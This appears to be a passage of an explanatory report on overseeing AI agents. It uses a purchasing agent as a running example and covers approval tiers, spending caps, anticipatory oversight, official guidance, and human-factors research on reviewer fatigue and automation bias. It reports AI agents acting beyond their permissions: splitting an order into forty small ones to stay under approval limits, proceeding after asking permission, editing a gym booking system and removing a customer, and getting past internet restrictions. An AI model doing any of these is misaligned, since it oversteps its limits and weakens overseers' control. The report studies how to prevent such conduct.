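| Order of $500 to $10,000 from an existing supplier | One approver |
| Order above $10,000 | Two approvers, one of them from finance |
| First order from a new supplier, whatever the amount | At least one approver |
| Change or cancellation of a contract | At least one approver |
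| Payment, or a change to a supplier's bank details | No access |

An AI agent that buys supplies for a company can order $320 of bolts without approval, but a $7,400 order of steel waits for the manager. A $90 sample from a firm the company has never used also waits. Losing $90 would be trivial, but once the firm counts as an existing supplier, the agent can order from it without asking.

The last two rows cover actions that have no immediate cost. A rule based only on price would let the agent cancel the steel contract at two in the morning, but under this table it has to wait until someone arrives at nine. Changing bank details is worse, because it can redirect every later payment to a thief. The agent doesn't need to do this, so the company withholds access instead of asking a person to approve each request.

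### Forty orders of $490

Suppose the agent now has to buy $19,600 worth of fasteners. A single order would need two approvers. The agent instead places forty orders of $490, all of which pass, and by evening it has committed the company to spending $19,600 that no one approved. It may have split the order because small orders arrive sooner, not to evade the limit. Human buyers with a spending limit also split orders, sometimes for equally innocent reasons.

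The table fails because it considers one order at a time. A cumulative cap repairs this by keeping a running total. Let *a* be the amount of a new order and *S* the total that the agent has already ordered without approval in the past seven days. The order passes only if

*a* < $500 and *S* + *a* ≤ $2,000.

Four orders of $490 come to $1,960. The fifth would bring the total to $2,450, so it waits for approval from a person, who can see the other four and ask what is going on.

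The agent can still spend $19,600 without approval by placing four $490 orders a week for ten weeks, since each week's spending is within the weekly cap. The weekly cap only limits how fast unapproved spending grows, so the company also needs a cap on the total over a longer period. With a further limit of $10,000 a quarter, the agent could place twenty of these orders, for $9,800, before the twenty-first needed approval.

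The company should keep one running total for the whole task, and every helper the agent creates should draw on it. If ten helpers each had their own $2,000 allowance, they could place four $490 orders apiece and reach $19,600 in a week again. The software must also set the money aside before it releases an order. Otherwise, two $490 orders that arrive at the same moment, when the total stands at $1,470, will both appear to fit. The same problem arises at the next boundary, where two orders of $9,900 would avoid the second approver.

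### Making an approval gate hold

An agent told to ask first may still act without approval. In testing, GPT-6 Astra sometimes asked for permission and then went ahead without it. To prevent this, the manufacturer's purchasing software should hold each order until an approver signs in with a credential that the agent doesn't have. Luo and Leon-Garcia propose a general version of this design in *Agent-Native Applications* (2026). A written specification lists what the agents may do and where they must pause for a person. Separate software checks their requests against it, so the limits don't depend on the agents' compliance.

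Each approval should cover one exact action. If the manager agrees on Tuesday to pay $7,400 for steel and the price rises to $9,100 on Wednesday, the agent should have to ask again, even though both amounts fall in the same row. Approvals should expire, and silence should count as a refusal. Since silence could then halt the factory while the manager is on a plane, she needs a deputy. The deputy has to be a person, because an agent may take another agent's message as authorisation, as happened in the Hugging Face incident.

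A request that reads "4 tonnes of steel, $7,400" gives the manager little information for a decision. She could judge it much better if it also showed that the price is 6% below last month's, that the supplier charges 15% for a cancellation, and that current stock will last nine days. She may also want to change the request rather than just accept or refuse it. Bengio and colleagues describe how LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a person approve, edit or reject each tool call. OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required the user to keep watching on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

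Designers also have to decide how the software recognises that it has reached an approval gate. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) combines fixed rules for plainly forbidden actions with a language model's judgement for ambiguous ones. In its example of an email agent, approval is due "after email is generated", and the activity log shows a language model reading the progress records to decide whether that has happened. This is flexible, but the agent may skip the gate if the model misjudges this. Where a rule depends on a number such as $500, ordinary code should decide, and a model should be able to add a gate but not remove one.

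People who receive too many approval requests start agreeing without reading them, which is a reason to loosen the rules as the agent proves itself. Bengio and colleagues favour this, and GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that Australian government advice on using agents in cyber defence does too. The company should be careful about what it counts as proof, because a hundred sensible orders for bolts are weak evidence that the agent can judge a new supplier, and a good record under one model may not carry over when the provider replaces it.

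### Whether rules written beforehand count as oversight

The agent places a $320 order at three in the morning, while the manager is asleep. Baum and colleagues argue that, under certain conditions, she is still overseeing the agent through the rules she set, and they call this anticipatory oversight. One could instead say that she merely gave it instructions.

Their argument starts by distinguishing reasons close to an action from reasons distant from it. A self-driving car may respond perfectly to every reason to brake or change lanes and still ignore the driver's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. They make the same point with the research leader's correspondence agent, which declines each meeting for a good reason, such as a full diary. Over a week, though, most of the refusals go to students, who tend to ask at short notice, even though the leader cares a great deal about supervising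 them. Someone who reviewed the refusals one at a time might have approved them all. The problem with the forty orders also lies in their pattern.

To judge a pattern, people need a standard, and the agent can follow that standard only if it has it before it starts. Baum and colleagues call the standard a normative agenda. It contains four kinds of material:

- purposes, with their order of priority
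- boundaries on what the agent may do and use
- considerations to weigh where the rules run out, such as the importance of supervision
- triggers that send a matter back to a person

The manufacturer's purpose statement and rule table cover most of this, but they contain few considerations apart from the ban on telling suppliers anything false.

Baum and colleagues count writing the agenda as oversight because the agenda continues to control what the agent does. If the manager changes the agenda, the agent's behaviour must change with it. She must also keep inspecting and revising it, and return during the work when a trigger fires. They present this as an addition to live supervision.

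Rules alone do not give a manager adequate oversight of an agent. A manager who writes the table of limits and approvals but never opens the log has directed the agent, but she can't correct problems she doesn't know about. Baum and colleagues accept this, and warn that written agendas and inspection schedules can become "oversight theatre", which meets the paperwork requirements without changing how the agent runs.

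Their account also covers who must explain a mistake. Suppose the manager wrote sensible rules, read the logs and revised the rules, but the agent still did a kind of harm that her job required her to guard against. Baum and colleagues hold that she owes the injured party an explanation even though she did nothing wrong, a duty they call strict moral answerability. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects to this kind of view because he thinks people are answerable only where they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and nobody has that opportunity with a harm they couldn't foresee. The reply, which Kiener developed in earlier work, is that the manager had her opportunity beforehand, when she could take precautions against that type of harm. This is convincing for a familiar type of harm, such as late deliveries, but weaker for a new type, because people don't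 take precautions against something that has never occurred to them.

The account covers only one person who directs one or more agents. Baum and colleagues say that it needs further work before it applies to institutions or to several people who share the job. At the manufacturer, the finance director may set the caps, while the IT manager sets the access and the purchasing manager sets the purpose. All three could do their own parts well and still leave a gap between them.

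### A situation nobody foresaw

In a notice of 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) relays an ABC News report about an AI assistant that was booking gym classes for its user. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this. A spending cap would not have helped, because removing someone from a waiting list costs nothing.

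The purchasing agent could face a similar situation if steel were scarce and a flaw in a supplier's website let any customer cancel another customer's reservation. The agent could cancel one and order the steel for $450. Nothing in the rule table would stop it, because the supplier is an existing one, the manufacturer's own contracts are unchanged, and the amount is under $500.

One fix is to add a final row that reads "anything not listed above waits for a person". The agent could then cancel the reservation only if someone approved. But software can apply that row only if it can tell one action from another. If the agent orders through a narrow tool that accepts only a supplier, an item and a quantity, it has no way to cancel anything. If it works through a web browser, the order and the cancellation are both clicks on a page, and the software may not detect that the cancellation is an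 unlisted action. The company's protection against unexpected actions therefore depends a good deal on which tools it gives the agent.

Anticipatory oversight could add two further protections to the agenda: a consideration such as "don't gain at another customer's expense", and a trigger for unfamiliar situations. Both rely on the agent to recognise its situation on a website full of order numbers, which is a noisy context. *Discerning What Matters*, a 2025 paper by Kilov and colleagues that Baum and colleagues cite, found that language models do well on tidy ethical test cases but struggle to pick out what is morally relevant in noisy contexts.

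If the agent misses the point, the manager may find the cancellation in the log and write a new rule. The rule will protect the next customer, but the first has already lost the steel. Baum and colleagues concede that no agenda can be complete. For actions that nobody can undo, it is therefore sensible to make the agent wait for approval by default. Waiting can also do harm. If a flood closes the usual supplier on a Sunday and another firm will hold its last steel only until noon, the rule about new suppliers could stop the production line on Monday. Having a deputy who answers the phone reduces that risk but does not remove it.

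### What official guidance recommends

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched one of the most detailed official frameworks, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, on 22 January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts: assessing and limiting risks at the outset, making humans meaningfully accountable, putting technical controls in place, and enabling users to act responsibly. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

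The framework asks organisations to define points at which an agent needs human approval. According to Bengio and colleagues, its four triggers are high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and boundaries set by the user. The manufacturer's first table did not cover outlier behaviour. If the company usually places five small orders a week, forty in a day would be an obvious outlier, so this trigger could catch the split order even without a cumulative cap. The trigger works only if someone has established what is normal, which is difficult in an agent's first week.

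The NCSC published further advice on 20 August, after the summer's incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes it as interim, with formal guidance to follow. Gulf News reports that the NCSC recommends organisations give an agent only the resources its task needs, use several layers of protection, and watch for attempts to gain wider access. SC Media UK's *UK NCSC urges caution with autonomous AI agents* adds that they should decide how much autonomy the task requires and avoid relying solely on safeguards built into the system. For higher-risk uses the NCSC recommends a sandbox, an isolated environment from which the agent can reach only what it needs. Bengio and colleagues report Anthropic's view that such isolation must cover both files and network connections, because an agent that an attacker controls could use either one to escape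 the limits on the other.

Official bodies agree much more about least privilege than about which tasks an agent should be given. Singapore's approval triggers imply that an agent may handle high-stakes matters if a person approves at the right moment. The five countries' guidance says that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Under that guidance, the manufacturer could let its agent compare quotes and reorder bolts but not change contracts, even with a person's approval. The stricter advice makes sense for a company that has never run an agent, but it is harder to defend as a permanent rule, since a person who reviews one contract change a month is well placed to catch a mistake.

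The NCSC advised in May that an agent isn't ready for deployment if an organisation can't "understand, monitor or contain" its actions, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Baum and colleagues would also defer high-risk deployments until systems let people express an agenda as reasons, interpret the agent's behaviour in light of that agenda and revise it quickly. They doubt that current systems allow this.

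### How good the evidence is

Some arguments for limits don't depend on experiments. If the purchasing software enforces the weekly cap correctly, the agent can't commit more than $2,000 a week without approval, however badly it behaves. An agent that doesn't have a payment credential can't use it to make a payment. These guarantees depend on the software that enforces them, and OpenAI's agents got past the restrictions on their internet access in July.

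The incidents of 2026 provide some support for access limits, since a working restriction on internet access would have prevented Claude's three break-ins. OpenAI measured the hundredfold drop under ChatGPT's instructions and software, but it tested its own model and changed several things at once, so the drop can't be credited to access limits in particular.

The evidence for approval tiers and written agendas is weaker. Cheng and colleagues describe their email agent as an illustration, not an empirical evaluation. Luo and Leon-Garcia's prototype shows that software can enforce such a specification, but not that companies using it suffer less harm. The procurement attack in the five countries' guidance is hypothetical. Bengio and colleagues judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, but they also say the evidence behind their principles varies considerably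 in maturity and call for research on which practices work in real use. According to DIGIT, the NCSC expects effective practice to change as the evidence develops.

A useful study would compare similar companies with and without spending caps and approval requirements, and count careless approvals and late orders as well as the bad purchases the rules prevented. A cap limits how much an agent can spend without review, but the person reviewing an order may still miss a problem with it.

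## Why people who supervise automated systems miss errors

A manager who approves a bad order usually had the chance to see that it was bad. Psychologists were studying why people overlook such errors decades before AI agents existed, and much of the later research builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about industrial plants run by automatic controls. She observed that designers automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, but then leave those operators the jobs that nobody knew how to automate, mainly watching the controls and taking over when they fail.

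People are bad at supervising automated systems. Their attention lapses, they defer to the machine, they lose track of what it is doing, and in time they may lose the skill to do the work themselves.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

Experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950 showed that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Bainbridge concluded from this that monitoring for rare faults is "humanly impossible" and that an automatic alarm has to do it. But then somebody must notice when the alarm fails, and the operator will be no better at that. Managers often try to force attention by making operators keep a written log, but Bainbridge pointed out that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

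A purchasing manager who approves an agent's requests has more to do than Mackworth's subjects, since requests keep arriving, but bad requests are still rare. The best measurement of how people handle those rare bad requests comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Through a research firm, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, but the firm recorded the answer.

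Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

These figures probably understate what a careful engineer would catch. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage anything they cared about. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been the quickest to click, in which case fatigue explains only part of the fall. Anthropic had a reason to make human review look bad, because it published the results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check. Even so, six in seven testers approved commands that were meant to be easy to catch. The errors that matter to a purchasing manager, such as a slightly wrong delivery clause, are much harder to spot.

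### Deferring to the machine

People sometimes accept a machine's answer even when they are looking at evidence that it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. A manager with this bias might open a contract, see a cancellation charge that an AI agent has left out, and assume the agent took it into account. Inattention therefore can't explain every missed error. A related habit, complacency, is checking less because the system has been right so often, so a complacent manager might not open the contract at all.

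In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy also fell, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

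Bainbridge called such checks "an impossible task" because a company installs an automatic system to make certain decisions better than its staff can, and then asks the same staff to confirm that the decisions are good. If the system weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person can't check its reasoning step by step. She can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, often using the same intuition the company had thought inadequate.

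People can't check a plant's controls as they run if the controls calculate faster than anyone can follow, but they can check some of an AI agent's decisions, because checking can be much easier than doing. An agent might take an hour to find a cheaper steel supplier, while a manager can find out in two minutes that the supplier has no trading history. The manager needs to see the contract or the company register itself, because if she relies only on the agent's summary, whatever misled the agent will mislead her too.

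### Losing track of the situation

A supervisor must know what is going on before taking over. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually run plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has only been monitoring doesn't have that feel when the alarm sounds, and has to act on very little information until there is time to learn more.

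In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task and an expert system (a program that applies stored rules to reach a decision), then had the program fail. People who had a poor grasp of the situation took longer to make decisions on their own afterwards. Endsley and Kiris thought people had most likely lost awareness because they shifted from working things out to passively receiving information. The amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept before the failure.

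That finding suggests leaving people part of the work, and a later experiment by Endsley and David Kaber shows that it matters which part. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), people did best in normal conditions when the computer carried out the actions. But when the automation failed, they recovered worse than people who had still been carrying out the actions themselves.

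Automation can also hide a developing fault. Bainbridge warned that a controller that keeps correcting for a problem will "camouflage" it until it is out of control. Suppose one of the manufacturer's steel suppliers is going bankrupt and delivering less each week. The purchasing agent makes up the shortfall with small orders from other firms. Each order is sensible and stock levels look normal, so the manager doesn't learn of the trouble until the other firms run out. Bainbridge's rule was that automatic systems "should fail obviously", so the agent should have told her about the pattern.

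### Losing the skill to take over

Skills fade when people don't use them. Bainbridge described experienced operators who could move a process to a new setting in a few smooth steps, where beginners overshot and had to correct. She argued that after years of monitoring, an experienced operator may be a beginner again. But people take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

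The most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems mark suspected adenomas on the doctor's screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Because the system was on for some days and off for others, the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

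One study examined 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days when they worked without it, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. They suspect that doctors who get used to the help become less motivated and less focused without it.

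Other explanations are possible, as Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Budzyń and colleagues also list many. The study was observational, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods because Poland had suspended a screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. Detection on days with AI was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%, though that difference could be due to chance. If only the doctors' skill had changed, one would expect the AI to make up for more of the loss. The average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination hardly changed.

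In a longer study, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years and more than 4,700 matched cases, and found no decline in their detection rate in examinations without AI. Doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, while the rest stayed about the same. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on the study, welcomes the result but notes that the team included developers of the AI system. It also says the Polish decline was worst among less experienced doctors, which is a mistake, since all 19 were veterans. The three-month and three-year studies disagree, so loss of skill among experienced doctors is a reasonable worry but has not been established.

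People who use AI from the start may never learn to do the work themselves. Bainbridge foresaw this problem in automated plants, where the first supervisors had run the plant by hand and were "riding on their skills", which their successors would not have. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested a similar idea in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised trial published by Anthropic. Fifty-two software engineers, most of them junior, learned an unfamiliar programming library, half with an AI assistant and half without. The AI users finished the task about two minutes sooner, which could be chance. In a quiz immediately afterwards, they averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which a person must be able to do to check an agent's work.

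The trial was small and covered a single session, so it can't show what happens over a career. Engineers who asked the assistant to explain things scored much better than those who had it write the code, which suggests that the way people use it matters. But the engineers chose their own approach, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener learners to begin with.

### Four hundred requests a day

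The failures of attention and deference have a cost that a company can estimate. Suppose the manufacturer's agents send the purchasing manager 400 approval requests a day and she spends 30 seconds on each. That takes 12,000 seconds, or 3 hours 20 minutes. One request in 200 is bad, so she receives two bad requests a day and ten in a five-day week. In general, if *N* is the number of requests, *b* the share that are bad and *c* the share of bad ones she catches, then

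bad actions that pass = *N* × *b* × (1 − *c*).

If reviewers see 2,000 requests a week and catch 60% of bad actions, about four bad actions get through each week. The 60% is an assumption, and it is higher than the catch rates in Anthropic's trial.

| Catch rate | Bad actions caught per week | Bad actions that pass | Review time per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (assumed) | 6 | 4 | 2 h 47 min |
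| 17% (testers early in a session) | 1.7 | 8.3 | 9 h 48 min |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 1.4 | 8.6 | 12 h 15 min |
| 5% (testers after 50 or more requests) | 0.5 | 9.5 | 33 h 20 min |

In the last row of the table, the manager spends over 16 hours a week reviewing actions and stops one bad one every two weeks. The company might still think this worthwhile if that action would have bankrupted it, but the review is no longer much of a safeguard.

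False alarms make things worse. If she also wrongly queries 5% of the good requests, that is about 20 a day, against 1.2 bad ones caught, so roughly 17 of every 18 queries she raises are groundless. Each leads to a conversation with an impatient colleague, and before long she will reasonably conclude that the agent is usually right when they disagree. That is correct on average but wrong for the bad requests she is employed to catch. This is one way automation bias can develop in a conscientious person.

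### Fewer approvals, or less oversight?

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic, which takes this as a sign that many click without reading. They may, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to show it, because a perfect reviewer in the example above would approve 99.5%. The trial is better evidence, and so are the steps people take to avoid being asked. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

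People who stop approving each of an agent's actions may still be supervising it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40%, according to Blockchain News. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work in response to a message), compared with 5% for beginners.

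Anthropic's summary of the findings describes this as a change of method, with people no longer reviewing each action but stepping in when needed. The Decoder was more skeptical, writing that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. Anthropic also concedes in the report, which The Greek Courier reprinted, that the software asks for approval of every action by default, so part of the change may just be people adjusting the settings to suit themselves.

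Users do seem to shift somewhat towards intervening when needed. Someone who approves each action has little reason to interrupt, because she can refuse the next one. Once she gives up approvals, she can only interrupt, so interruptions should rise if users are still watching. But the data don't include the errors that nobody interrupted, and people interrupt for many reasons, such as remembering something they forgot to mention. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from others from the start. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, which could mean that Claude made fewer mistakes or that people left more of them uncorrected.

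If ordinary users resemble the testers, the approvals they gave up caught perhaps one in seven dangerous commands. They lost some oversight, but much less than the number of abandoned approvals suggests. How much they gained by watching and interrupting is unknown, because nobody has published an experiment that measures it. Researchers could plant the same dangerous command in sessions where users approve each step and in sessions where they watch and can interrupt, then count how often each group stops it in time.

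### When a duty to oversee does harm

A law can require a person to review a machine's decisions, but it can't ensure that the person does it well. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, based an argument on this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of the algorithms governments use in decisions about the public. Some prohibited decisions made by software alone, while others required that officials be able to overrule the software or that their role in the decision be "meaningful".

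Green argues that, on the available evidence, people can't do what human oversight policies require, because they defer to the software when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right. Green also argues that promising human review of every decision makes it easier for an agency to adopt a system that would otherwise be too unreliable or too controversial. The promise gives the public a false sense of security and lets the agency and its supplier blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. On this view, a useless safeguard is worse than none because without it someone might have refused to buy the system.

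The studies above largely support the first objection, although they show that people review badly, not that they add nothing. The testers who refused the dangerous command did stop it. The second objection is harder to test because there is no record of which systems governments would have rejected without the option of a human-review clause. It is still plausible, and private firms face the same temptation. At 400 requests a day, the manufacturer could truthfully tell nervous suppliers that "a person approves every order", but that approval would give them almost no protection.

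Green wanted to shift the burden of oversight from the reviewer to the institution. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would review the justification and evidence before the agency used the algorithm.

When a manager approves a bad order, the record shows her name and the time she approved it. It doesn't show that she had 30 seconds to review it, that it was her 312th request of the day, or that someone else had set the volume. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact to protect the passengers, the human supervisor absorbs the blame, which protects the company that designed the system.

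Elish's idea fits some cases better than others. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, although federal investigators found that its poor supervision of drivers and its failure to guard against their complacency contributed to the crash. Vasquez had working brakes and could have watched the road, so she deserved some of the blame. But Uber had given her a monitoring job that Bainbridge would have called impossible for one person, and it could have changed that job. It is more unjust to blame a reviewer who does her best at a task nobody could do well. Rules on stopping an AI system also rarely settle who is accountable if nobody acts in time, as Perez (2026) points out in *The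 Law of Stop*.

### Keeping reviewers effective

Most of these problems get smaller if people review fewer, better-chosen requests. Suppose the manager in the earlier example still spends 3 hours 20 minutes a day on reviews, but the company's rules now send her only 40 requests a day, so she can spend five minutes on each. With that much time and the documents in front of her, assume she catches 90% of the bad requests she sees. If the rules send her eight of the week's ten bad requests, she stops 7.2 and 2.8 get through, compared with four when she skimmed everything. If the rules send her only five, she stops 4.5 and 5.5 get through, which is worse than before. The rules must send her at least two-thirds of the bad requests for her to stop as many as she did by skimming, because she used to catch 60% of all bad requests and now catches 90% of those she sees.

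So how well the company selects requests for review matters more than how carefully the reviewer checks them. It can select them using spending limits or the triggers that Baum and colleagues want people to set beforehand. It should also review a few of the other 360 requests at random, because it has no other way to learn what its rules miss.

Asking people to approve plans instead of single steps may also help. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. People evidently read the plans, but this doesn't prove that they catch more dangers, because a user may reject a safe plan that solves the wrong problem. Despite its findings about human review in general, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

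A company can find out how many bad requests its reviewers miss by occasionally slipping in fake ones that do nothing if someone approves them, as Anthropic did. Airports do this with baggage screeners, using X-ray software that inserts images of weapons and tells screeners straight away whether they noticed. A company can hardly learn its reviewers' catch rate any other way, and the fakes also make bad requests less rare, which should help reviewers pay attention.

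Bainbridge opposed artificially raising the rate of computer failure, arguing that it would teach operators to distrust the system. She cited a study in which people with a computer aid did worse overall because they made every decision themselves and then had the extra work of checking the computer. Her objection to planting errors is weaker when reviewers know that the company does it and learn at once which errors were planted, since they then have no reason to blame the agent. It still limits how many errors a company can plant, and a small number gives only a rough estimate of the share a reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the reviewer's true rate could be from about 40% to 80%.

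The company should also record how often each reviewer rejects or changes a request. A low rate could mean that the agent is performing well or that the reviewer is inattentive, so the rate is hard to interpret without the reviewer's results on the planted errors. Changes within a day are more informative. If a reviewer rejects 4% of requests in her first half hour and 1% of similar requests in her third hour, she is probably tired. Managers should avoid setting a target rate, because a reviewer who must reject 5% of requests will find harmless ones to reject.

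Reviewers need time set aside for reviewing. A manager who fits 400 requests between meetings will give each less than 30 seconds. Mackworth's half hour is a sensible first guess for how long a reviewer should work without a break. Anthropic's testers were catching very little by the 50th request, and 50 requests at 30 seconds each take 25 minutes, though the match may be a coincidence because the two tasks were quite different. A reviewer must also be able to refuse requests without facing pressure. If every refusal delays a shipment and brings a call from the production manager, she will soon learn which requests not to question. A written rule that she may hold any request for a day without the delay counting against her would protect her more than a reminder about automation bias, although the EU's AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems be made aware of that bias.

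Bainbridge suggested that operators maintain their skills by running the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or by training on a simulator where that isn't feasible. Similarly, the purchasing manager could negotiate one contract a month herself. Such practice costs money and looks wasteful while the agent is doing well. Bainbridge noted that, ironically, the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in and so get almost no practice from ordinary work.

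There is little evidence that these measures work for people who supervise AI agents. Most of it comes from cockpits, control rooms and airports, where operators watch the same process for years, while an agent's tasks can change from one day to the next. Some failures also happen too fast for any reviewer to respond. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

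## How users can stop setting the direction

A purchasing manager who reviews an AI agent's requests only answers yes or no to what it proposes. She could catch every bad request and still stop directing the agent, leaving her little say in what her company is trying to achieve. Some critics of AI agents expect this to happen widely. They fear that people will passively receive what AI systems propose, and that new products, research and policies will follow whatever the systems happen to suggest.

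### From a ranked list to a default

The worry describes a sequence of four steps:

1. The system drafts the options.
2. The user picks one of them.
3. The picks become defaults, which apply unless someone objects.
4. The user no longer forms goals independently.

At the manufacturer, the manager might start in January by asking her agent how to cut supply costs. The agent ranks three strategies: buy all the steel from one supplier, sign two-year contracts, or switch to a cheaper maker of fasteners. She picks the second because she remembers a supplier that went bankrupt and doesn't want to depend on one firm. In April the agent, which keeps notes on her earlier choices, puts long contracts at the top of its next list, and she agrees. In July the company makes two-year renewals automatic. The following January, she starts the planning round by asking the agent what the purchasing strategy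 should be.

Each step is sensible, and none of it counts as autonomous initiative, because a person asked for every list and approved every strategy. But the agent proposes only things that a buyer can do with contracts, emails and orders. A redesigned bracket that needs a fifth less steel might save more than all three strategies, but the agent has never seen the engineering drawings. In the first January, the manager might have asked the engineers. By the second, she is carefully comparing three strategies and rejecting two, and she has no reason to feel that anything is missing.

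Rejecting an agent's proposals is weak evidence that a user is in charge. Claude Code's users reject many of its plans, but a manager who rejects two of the three strategies an agent proposes is still using one that came from the agent.

Most organisations have always worked by the first three steps. Chief executives choose between options that their staff prepare, and they usually still have aims of their own. An AI agent may differ in two ways. Staff proposals come from departments that disagree with one another, while the agent's whole list comes from one model. And an executive who dislikes every option may wait weeks for new ones, which gives her time to think of her own, whereas an agent can produce three more in a minute. We need evidence to tell whether these differences are enough to bring about the fourth step, and much of the research that people cite for it is about the first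 three.

### What workers report

The best-known survey is *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft. They collected 936 real examples of generative AI use from 319 knowledge workers who used it at work at least once a week. The workers said they had thought critically in about three-fifths of the examples. They reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in themselves. They also said their thinking had shifted from gathering information towards checking the AI's answers, fitting them to the task and steering the work.

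Steering is a form of direction, so this survey partly supports both sides. However, it measures what people believe about their own thinking, and someone who has stopped thinking critically is unlikely to notice. It also does not show that confidence in AI causes people to think less. Some of the workers may have trusted the AI on tasks where it was reliable and checking would have wasted time.

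*Artificial Intelligence Leadership and the Decoupling of Human Agency* (Ignjatović Pertini and Vujko, 2026) reports a survey about companies rather than single tasks. The survey used Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, to reach 3,079 people whose employers use AI. Each person rated 25 statements from 1 to 5. The statements covered "AI leadership" (roughly, how far managers use AI for decisions and strategy and encourage others to do so), how intensively the company uses AI, human capabilities, and innovation.

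Respondents who scored one standard deviation higher on AI leadership scored about 0.62 standard deviations higher on innovation activity and 0.57 lower on human capabilities. With AI leadership in the model, human capabilities had no significant link to innovation (coefficient 0.011). Ignjatović Pertini and Vujko conclude that innovation in such companies is becoming "decoupled" from human agency.

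The data don't support so strong a conclusion. The survey didn't test respondents' capabilities. Its statements on capabilities cover topics such as decision autonomy, creative freedom and the value of human expertise, so a low score may mean that people had less room to use their abilities, not that they had lost them. One of the six innovation items is "AI ideation", which raises the innovation scores of companies with AI-minded managers more or less by construction. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a company whose jobs were already tightly scripted might find AI-led management easier to adopt. The paper describes effects throughout, but its limitations section acknowledges that a one-off survey of perceptions limits what anyone can infer about causes.

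### Experiments on whether ideas grow alike

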